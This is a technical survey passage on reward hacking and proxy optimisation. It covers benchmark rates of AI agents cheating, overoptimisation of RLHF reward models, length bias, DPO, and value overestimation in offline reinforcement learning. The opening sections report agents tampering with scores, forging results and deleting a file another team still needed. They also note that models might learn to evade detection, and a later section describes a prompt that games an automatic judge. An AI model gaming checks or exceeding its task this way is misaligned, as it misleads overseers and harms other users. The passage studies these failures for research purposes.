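The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. It covers 20 models and defines the reward-hacking rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9%. The tracker's own page lists a much lower rate, 8.0%, for Google's newer Gemini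 4 Neon than the one reported for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Because the result is an average over 25 scenarios, a model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the others gets a rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not for the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. The company keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, which also prevents outsiders from checking them.

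Gray Swan's idea of cheating is also broader than gaming a test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Thaman's six classes would not obviously cover this, since the agent did not tamper with a score or forge a result. The 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore measure different things, and the difference between them does not show that reward hacking has more than quadrupled.

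OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had METR's highest detected cheating rate in June, and its GPT-6.2 Astra had Gray Swan's lowest in December. OpenAI may well have reduced the problem in between, but these results don't establish it because the two organisations used different tasks, tools and definitions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoids comparing numbers across papers whose methods differ in this way. It treats an earlier METR report on cheating as a set of examples, not as an estimate of how common cheating is.

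A single model's rate of reward hacking can vary widely with its instructions. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, OpenAI's o1-preview went from no reward hacking under one wording to at least 39% when told to perform at all costs. The measured rate also depends on how cheating is detected. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR first looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 in runs with suspiciously high scores. Reading every run of the affected tasks turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not raised the score. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases in programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little.

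The cheating rate on a fixed set of tasks could also fall only because the tasks have become easy for newer models. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without adding new shortcuts, and no model cheated less on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not cheated on the standard versions, cheated at rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on the harder ones, although neither increase is statistically significant alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. If models cheat more when honest work is difficult, a stronger model will cheat less on old tasks even if it behaves the same as before on tasks near the limit of its ability.

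METR says it might become more worried if future models show much less bad behaviour, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating is reassuring only if the detector would have caught the cheating.

The cheating rates are comparable between models that took the same test under the same conditions. Such comparisons show that reinforcement learning on exploitable tests can increase cheating, and that current models differ greatly in how much they cheat. The rates do not yet show whether the problem is growing or shrinking. That would require testing successive models with the same procedure, on tasks that become harder as the models improve. Gray Swan runs each new release on its benchmarks, and the results could provide part of this evidence.

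### Why more data does not correct the reward

More recordings would have corrected the value function that overrated the quick carry, because some would have shown a broken mug. If the designer instead forgot to penalize breakage, the quick carry would keep its inflated score no matter how many attempts were made.

The difference is visible in the formula for expected return. Let R be a reward that captures the intended objective, R̂ the reward the designer actually wrote, and F(s,a) the discounted visit count. The hand-written reward then overstates a policy's return by

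Σ [R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)] · F(s,a)

The number of training episodes does not appear in this expression. More episodes give a more precise estimate of the score under R̂ and help the policy raise that score, but they do not bring R̂ closer to R. They can make the result worse if they help the policy reach states where R̂ is too high, as longer training did in Riverraid.

The remedy is to rewrite the specification, and how to do so depends on the kind of error. A misweighted reward needs different weights. In the merging example, the designer should measure commuting time directly. A city that monitors only its highways should monitor its local streets too.

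For a language model, the specification includes everything that affects the score, so rewriting it includes protecting the scoring script as well as improving the tests. Thaman checked each step, varied intermediate results, protected the scoring and restricted access to files, which reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models had not needed the shortcuts to get good results. Protecting the scoring had the largest single effect, reducing exploits by 41.5%.

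Rewriting a reward or test fixes only the omissions that someone has noticed. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, and designers can end up patching one exploit after another. The phase transitions that Pan and colleagues found make patching harder, because a small policy may behave well under a reward that a larger one will exploit.

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that recordings of human players, or a small amount of human feedback on whole races, might have kept the boat on course. Both contain information about what people want from a race, and more races scored by targets would not provide this information. Using either kind of data means replacing some or all of the hand-written reward with a learned one, which has its own errors.

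## Reward models learned from human preferences

Someone who cannot write a formula for a well-driven boat race can usually watch two recordings and say which was better. Preference learning collects many such choices and fits a reward model to them, which can then score outputs that nobody has judged. Like a hand-written reward, the model can reward the wrong behavior, because people may choose for reasons the designers did not intend. More comparisons will not correct this. Like an offline value function, the model can also give inaccurate scores to outputs unlike any in its training data, a problem that more comparisons can reduce.

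### From comparisons to a score

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out the standard procedure for language models. Developers first train a model on good example answers, which gives them the reference policy. This model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the one they prefer. To turn the choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y) and

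P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is three points ahead wins 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves these win rates the same.

The reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a numerical score. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss, −ln P, over people's choices, where P is the probability it gives to the answer the person chose. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points above the other, and 2.13 when it scores two points below. The average excludes answers that nobody compared.

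Developers then optimise against the fitted scores. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to raise the score, usually with a KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling samples n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.

The divergence from best-of-n has a simple formula. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the reference policy's answers becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the returned answers gives

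KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives an upper limit on how far picking the best of n answers moves the policy. The limit is 1.8 nats for 16 answers, 5.9 nats for 1,000 and 10.0 nats for 60,000. Beyond small n, each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats. The actual divergence is below the limit when answers tie.

### How a preference for length gets in

The best-documented error in reward models is a bias toward long answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) traces this bias to the human preference data. People tend to prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, so the chosen answers in the data are longer than the rejected ones. A reward model can fit this data partly by scoring longer answers higher. The 2024 paper tested ten common reward models on detailed, original and concise versions of answers by GPT-4, and the scores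 fell consistently as the answers got shorter. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) likewise found a strong correlation between length and score across 4,000 answers from one model.

A correlation between length and reward does not prove that the reward model is wrong, since a longer answer may be better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges, in discussing its own attempt to remove the bias, that thorough explanations often deserve their higher ratings and that some users ask for them.

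In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, which reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting models. Either length accounts for much of what RLHF improved in their three settings, or the evaluations also favoured longer responses. They also tried a range of countermeasures and concluded that the bias towards length came mainly from the reward models.

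Answer length may be a fair guide to quality within the range people compared but a poor one far outside it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

Removing the preference for length does not solve the whole problem. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to one of their training methods, and quality still fell under heavy optimisation. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) describes the problem in robotics too, where planners exploit rewards learned from human preferences while searching for good actions.

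### The rise and fall of the gold score

To see where optimisation stops helping, researchers need to measure the true quality of the answers at every stage, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding experiment on the subject, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges.

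The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers described the gold score by its gain over the reference policy, R, and measured distance by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the results:

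Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at 6.25 nats with a gain of 1.25, and the gain would fall to zero by 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37% of the distance at which its gain disappears. Its formula probably fails very close to the reference policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

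The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to results already known.

Normally distributed noise independent of quality cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising with such noise. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to the extremal effect, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had smaller β, so their gold scores declined less. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

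Making the policy larger had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and also to go past the point where that score peaked. A KL budget that suits one method therefore may not suit the other. In this experiment, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early.

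The gold model makes the experiment possible but also limits it. It is the same kind of reward model as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that people would notice. The experiment also leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what they want, such as when they prefer answers that only look right.

A later test shows why developers should not compare reward models by the scores they give. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used each of three reward models to pick the best of up to 405 answers. On a common scale, the plain Bradley–Terry model scored its chosen answers higher than the other two models scored theirs, but a separate gold model gave the Bradley–Terry model's choices the lowest scores.

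### The same curve without a reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels. The policy's own probabilities then serve as the reward model.

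Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 judged the quality of the summaries. Under all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. The largest model trained with IPO, however, showed little or no decline.

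The reinforcement learning formula from the OpenAI experiment fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the evidence supports the shape of the curve more than any particular equation.

A small example shows how such a policy can go wrong without a separate reward model to exploit. Suppose there are three possible answers. One person preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody judged the third. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the two therefore reaches the same minimum loss as one that gives each of them the same tiny probability and almost always produces the third. In a larger toy problem, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods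 moved substantial probability onto sequences that were absent from the data.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 experiment found that more comparisons help, but no clean law for how much. The limit on the gain in true reward that Aouad and colleagues derived in September 2026 fills this gap:

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed true rewards, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt.

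The proof bounds the gain in two ways and keeps the smaller bound. The first uses only the KL budget. The reference policy does not depend on the rewards, so the rewards it collects are normally distributed. For a policy within K nats of it, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second bound uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The bound treats all others as average. The policy can therefore do no better than always choosing the highest-reward response among those 2pM. With normally distributed rewards, the expected reward of that response is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above average.

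Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and 1% of responses are relevant to any one prompt. Then 2pM is 2,000, and its logarithm is about 7.6. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of up to 2σ, and 4 nats allows up to 2.8σ. The limit reaches 3.9σ at 7.6 nats, and a larger budget does not raise it. A budget of 7.6 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 5,400 answers.

Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful KL budget by only 2.3 nats, to 9.9, and the limit on the gain to about 4.5σ. Doubling the limit to 7.8σ would take about 800 trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to increase the budget in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit errors when the data can't support a further gain.

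However, the theory gives a ceiling, and a developer could go wrong well below it. To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair among √(2M) responses. As the amount of data grows, the gain from this design comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. In the example, the design would rank 447 responses, only four or five of them relevant to a given prompt, and the gain would be about σ instead of 3.9σ. Other designs might do better, but a developer who does not know p cannot use the formula to find the right budget. The formula is more useful for deciding how much to adjust a working budget when the amount of data changes.

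The researchers tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and used each proxy to pick the best of n answers to new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

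With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the results rule out rapid growth more clearly than they confirm √(ln M). With the two larger proxies, √(ln M) beat ln M by a wider margin. Exponential tilting, which reweights sampled answers to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty, gave similar results.

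Noisy labels weakened the law's fit. When the researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them, the law explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, compared with 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract.

Three features of the experiment limit what developers can conclude from it. The fits describe the size of the peak gain but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they do not directly test the advice about budgets. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so a larger M always meant more prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. No policy in the experiment was trained with reinforcement learning, which uses KL differently from best-of-n.

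### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons it ranks correctly. That score depends on which outputs are common in the test data, but an optimised policy may produce very different ones.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a policy trained on a learned reward can remain worse than the best policy no matter how many comparisons are used to fit the reward. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons n grows, the error of the fitted reward, weighted by how well the data cover each direction in feature space, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But in some cases, the policy that maximizes the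 fitted reward earns at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, for every n above 1.

For example, suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. C has a 27% chance of winning its comparison. If it does, raising C's score always makes the recorded choices more probable, so the fit gives C the highest score allowed. The policy then always picks C and loses two points of true reward compared with A. The expected loss is at least 0.54, however large n is.

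A test on similar comparisons would not reveal the problem, since nearly all of them would compare A with B, which the reward model ranks correctly. Zhu and colleagues show that pessimism, which here means lowering C's score because the data contain so little information about it, lets the policy improve as data accumulate.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did.

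One explanation for such results, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that a reward model can rank outputs correctly but score them so similarly that the policy has little to learn from. Another is that some errors in the reward model do no harm.

### Harmless, helpful and stalling errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how errors affect policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient does not jump to the output with the highest score. It adjusts the policy gradually, and in the simplest case the push on each output y is

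π(y) · [r(y) − average r]

where the average is over the policy's current outputs. An output gains weight only if it scores above average, and it gains weight slowly if it is rare.

Two kinds of error are therefore mostly harmless. If a bad output wrongly scores 0.2 instead of 0 while the policy averages 0.5, training will still move away from it. And if the policy almost never produces an output, a wrong score for it has little effect. Response C might never cause trouble under policy gradient if the policy rarely produced it at the start. But rarity offers less protection the longer training runs. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, the initial probability that counts as safely small shrinks exponentially with training time. Rarity also offers no protection under best-of-n sampling, which will usually find a one-in-a-thousand error if n is large enough.

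Other errors in the reward help, because even a correct reward can slow learning. In one experiment, Shang and colleagues gave the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts by producing the best output 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% of the time and many different bad outputs the rest of the time, the average reward is −0.44. The push on each output is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.3 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37 for the mediocre output and 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014 for the best one. The policy therefore comes to produce mostly the mediocre output, and the best one becomes even rarer. Once nearly every output is mediocre, the average is close to 0.8 and there is almost no push left.

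If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, only the best output scores above average, and the policy moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time when the best output is rare enough at the start.

The same mechanism can make a moderate error in the proxy harmful. If a bad output wrongly receives a score of 0.8, the policy can get stuck on it, which delays learning, even though the best output still has the highest score. This is not reward hacking, since a policy that fully maximised the proxy would behave well.

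Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit of half a point for each could teach the model only the easier one, while a reward given only for satisfying both could teach both. The opposite also happened in some cases, so the finding supports testing both designs rather than ruling out partial credit.

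The proofs assume a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt. To test whether the ideas hold beyond these assumptions, Shang and colleagues devised a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores ranking mistakes when all of the worse outputs score below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. However, its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is not yet a reliable way to choose a reward model.

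### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimise against a flawed score by rewriting a model's instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with changing the model's weights and with selecting among its outputs. If a score overrates length, for example, training can make the model wordier, best-of-n can pick wordier answers, and a prompt optimiser can add an instruction to elaborate.

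Wahi gives an example from a deployed system in which an automatic judge scored a model's explanations of the defects it found. A revised prompt copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at finding defects did not change.

The rest of the comparison is theoretical, with no new experiments on language models. Its main example has five possible outputs and two flawed proxies. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs that together make up 4% of the reference policy's answers. The other overrates a worthless output that makes up half of the policy's answers. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.31. The table gives the results of optimising against each proxy, some of them calculated here from Wahi's figures.

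| Method | Rare outputs overrated: highest true reward | Rare outputs overrated: final true reward | Common output overrated: final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reweighting of all outputs, standing in for changes to the weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n, up to n = 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A limited shift in one direction, standing in for a prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The limited method is the safest when the errors are on rare outputs, because it cannot concentrate on those outputs. All three methods do badly when the error is on a common output, and the first two make the policy worse from the start, whereas the policy in the OpenAI experiment improved at first.

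The amount of change is therefore an unreliable measure of risk across methods. In another of Wahi's examples, one policy moves 0.28 nats from the reference and avoids the overrated output, while another moves 0.013 nats and produces it more often. If the error is bounded, a KL limit caps how much the gap between the proxy and the true reward can grow. Limiting the number of edits to a prompt does not guarantee this, because one added line can change a model's behaviour more than a page of new text.

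## Value functions learned from a fixed dataset

Unlike a reward model, which scores a finished output, a value function predicts future rewards. It learns partly from its own predictions, so an error in its estimate for one action can spread to its estimates for others, even when every recorded reward is correct.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, one of the most popular reinforcement learning methods, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from each action in each state. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates the estimate:

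Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is the target, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards it. Suppose a robot picks up a mug, an action that earns no reward and has a current estimate of 5. If the highest estimate among the next actions is 7.29 and γ is 0.9, the target is about 6.56. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to about 5.16.

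Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from each step without waiting for the end of the episode, but any error in the next state's highest estimate enters the target. Taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated.

Suppose the next state offers five actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent standard normal error. The highest of the five averages 1.16. The update passes this on, discounted, to the state before. If that state also has five actions with fresh errors, its highest estimate averages 1.16 + 0.99 × 1.16, or about 2.31, at γ = 0.99. After k rounds, the average is

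1.16 (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

The estimated return is about 11 after ten rounds and 74 after a hundred, and approaches 116. At γ = 0.9, the limit would be only 11.6. The example is severe because new errors enter at every round and no action is better than the others, but it shows how an agent can estimate a large return where there is no reward.

### The first diagnosis

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced many unexplained failures of Q-learning to this bias. They assumed that errors were spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, one update then overestimates the value by an average of

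γε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

For five actions and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the bias is about 1.15γ, almost the same as with normal errors. It disappears if the best action's true value is so far above the others that errors cannot change which action ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to cause more trouble in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

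Overestimation can also make the agent choose badly. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the values should rise steadily along the route, because discounting lowers those further from the goal. At γ = 0.99, the values of neighbouring steps differ by at most 0.01, so a small overestimate can reverse their order. For a 60-step route with five actions per step, Thrun and Schwartz expected Q-learning to fail if ε was above about 0.0094, whatever the discount factor.

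In a test of the theory, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Even with the best function approximator tested, learning failed completely at a discount factor of γ = 0.98. With one of the weaker ones, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

### Double Q-learning

*Double Q-learning* (Hado van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated Q-learning's overestimation bias with roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet lost 5.3 cents on average, so walking away was best. After 100,000 trials at γ = 0.95, Q-learning estimated each bet's value at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60, still far too high.

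A losing bet can acquire such a value within two trials. Suppose a bet on a single number wins on the first trial, for a profit of $35. The learning rate starts at 1, so the bet's estimate becomes $35. On the second trial the learning rate is ½, and every bet's target now includes 0.95 × 35 = 33.25. A bet that loses both times then has an estimate of (−1 − 1 + 33.25)/2, or about $15.60.

The recovery is very slow. With γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 1/n on the nth trial, an inflation shared by all the bets shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(1 − γ)), or n^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as many trials.

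Van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and train them on separate experiences. To update Q_A, the agent finds the action a* that Q_A rates highest in the next state, but takes its value from Q_B:

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α [r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a)]

Updates to Q_B swap the two functions' roles. In the example with five worthless actions, Q_A still overestimates the action it ranks highest, but Q_B's error for that action averages zero, so the estimate of the next state's value averages 0 instead of 1.16. In roulette, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

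Double Q-learning can underestimate values instead. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, and all estimates have standard normal errors. Q_A picks the better action 76% of the time, so Q_B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76, while an ordinary maximum would average 1.20. The true value of the best action is 1, so in this example double Q-learning underestimates it by 0.24, and the ordinary maximum overestimates it by 0.20. Van Hasselt found no significant underestimation in roulette.

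*Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) points out that Double DQN, which adapts the remedy to deep neural networks, trains only one Q-function and uses an older copy of it as the second. The copy probably shares many of the original's errors, which would weaken the remedy.

### What changes without new data

In online learning, the agent keeps collecting data, which gives further protection against overestimates. The agent tends to try actions it overrates, and the results lower its estimates. If an action has an estimate of 1.16 but a return of 0, one try at α = 0.1 lowers the estimate by about 0.12, and after a few tries another action looks best. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that overestimates can even help in online learning, because they lead the agent to explore actions it knows little about. The correction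 can still be slow, as it is in roulette.

In offline RL, the learner cannot observe what an untried action would have done. Suppose a dataset shows a robot only carrying a mug carefully, and the network assigns a value of 15 to throwing it, which was never tried. Once the robot has the mug, a careful carry is worth 7.29, so picking it up should have a target of 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. But the maximum selects throwing, which gives a target of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. The value of picking up the mug is then about twice what it should be, even though that action is in the data and its recorded reward is correct. Further training spreads the error to earlier states.

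Double Q-learning helps less with this kind of error. It relies on the errors in its two estimates being independent, but neither estimate is based on any data about throwing. If two similar networks extrapolate in the same way, both will overestimate the value of throwing.

### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues used the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic value estimates of actions that the data do not support. The dataset may not contain the action, or the recorded outcomes may misrepresent the odds, as the five lucky quick carries did. Even with enough records, training can fit a rare action poorly because common actions dominate the average error.

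To measure the damage, Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a method that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimates. They trained new DDPG agents without any interaction on three kinds of data:

| Data | How the researchers collected it | What happened to the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All the experience of a DDPG agent over a million steps, with heavy random noise in its actions | It performed worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were highly unstable. |
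| Concurrent | The growing experience of a second DDPG agent, which learned from the same data at the same time | It did worse than the second agent in every trial, and its estimates diverged while the other agent's stayed stable. |
| Imitation | A million steps by a fully trained agent | It soon abandoned the expert's actions, its estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn. |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. Only the agent that chose the actions in the data could test its own overestimates. In the imitation experiment, the network had little evidence that other actions were worse, because expert data show few mistakes. This helps explain a result that at first seems stranger, since the data contained only good behaviour.

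Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that when each action always has the same result, a policy's value can be calculated exactly from the data for every reward function only if the data include every action the policy takes in the states it visits. When results are random, an exact calculation may require an unlimited number of records of the same action.

Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), applies this idea to neural networks. One network learns to generate actions like those in the data. BCQ samples several of these actions, adjusts each slightly, and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. Without the adjustment, this is best-of-n sampling with a value function as the score. BCQ imitates the data when it draws one sample and makes no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when samples and adjustments are unlimited.

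BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every test, and its value estimates stayed stable. In a fourth test, which used 100,000 steps from an expert with noise added to its actions, BCQ strongly outperformed the noisy expert. Plain imitation did better than BCQ only on the clean expert data.

### How one error reaches other states

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, studied how these errors accumulate. Let ζₖ(s,a) be the total error after k rounds of Q-learning, and δₖ(s,a) the new error from fitting the latest targets. Then

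ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′,a′)]

where the maximum is over next actions. If every new error were 0.1, the limit on the total would settle at 0.1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.99. Training reduces the new errors only for recorded states and actions, though, and the maximum allows a single unrecorded action to set the limit.

Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard method, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy's actual returns were negative, but its estimated values were positive and large even on a logarithmic scale. More data did not solve the problem, because additional expert recordings still omit the actions that the expert avoids.

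Data from a completely random policy often caused less trouble because such a policy tries all actions equally often, so no action is out-of-distribution. TD3, an ordinary method, often learned well from random data but could not handle near-optimal data. Its targets already use the lower of two value estimates, but this was not enough to prevent the failure.

Kumar and colleagues thought BCQ stayed too close to the data. If the behaviour policy acts almost at random, a policy that must choose actions in similar proportions will act almost at random too. Their method, BEAR, is meant to let the new policy choose any action that the behaviour policy takes often enough, and choose it much more often than the behaviour policy does. They tested it on a million steps from a partly trained policy, which resemble the imperfect data that developers often have. BEAR beat BCQ and TD3 by large margins,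 while BCQ often did about as well as imitation.

These results show that a tight limit on the policy keeps its value estimates accurate but can exclude better behaviour that the data would support. BEAR also did not fully eliminate overestimation, since its performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

### The reward can be correct

Fujimoto and colleagues left the reward functions of their simulated tasks unchanged, and the recorded rewards were accurate. This was proxy exploitation but not reward hacking, because the policies exploited errors in their value networks.

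The difference affects how easily a developer can detect the problem. The boat in CoastRunners collected the points it was trained to collect, so its score did not reveal the problem. A policy that exploits its value function does not receive the return that the function predicts, so running the policy and comparing its actual return with the estimate exposes the error. In medicine or driving, however, developers often use offline RL to avoid such trial runs.

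Value estimates can also be checked without trial runs. If no single reward exceeds R, no return can exceed R/(1 − γ), so any higher estimate must be wrong. This check would have caught Thrun and Schwartz's worst cases only if γ was low enough, though they also knew that the robot could collect its reward of 1 just once, which implied a tighter limit. With repeated rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100, so a worthless action with an estimate of 90 would pass.

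### The highest values lie at the edge

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared recorded actions with the actions that a trained value network rated highest. It measured the size of each action as a share of the largest possible, so for a robot, a value of 1 means that every joint receives its maximum command in one direction or the other.

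| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued actions, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
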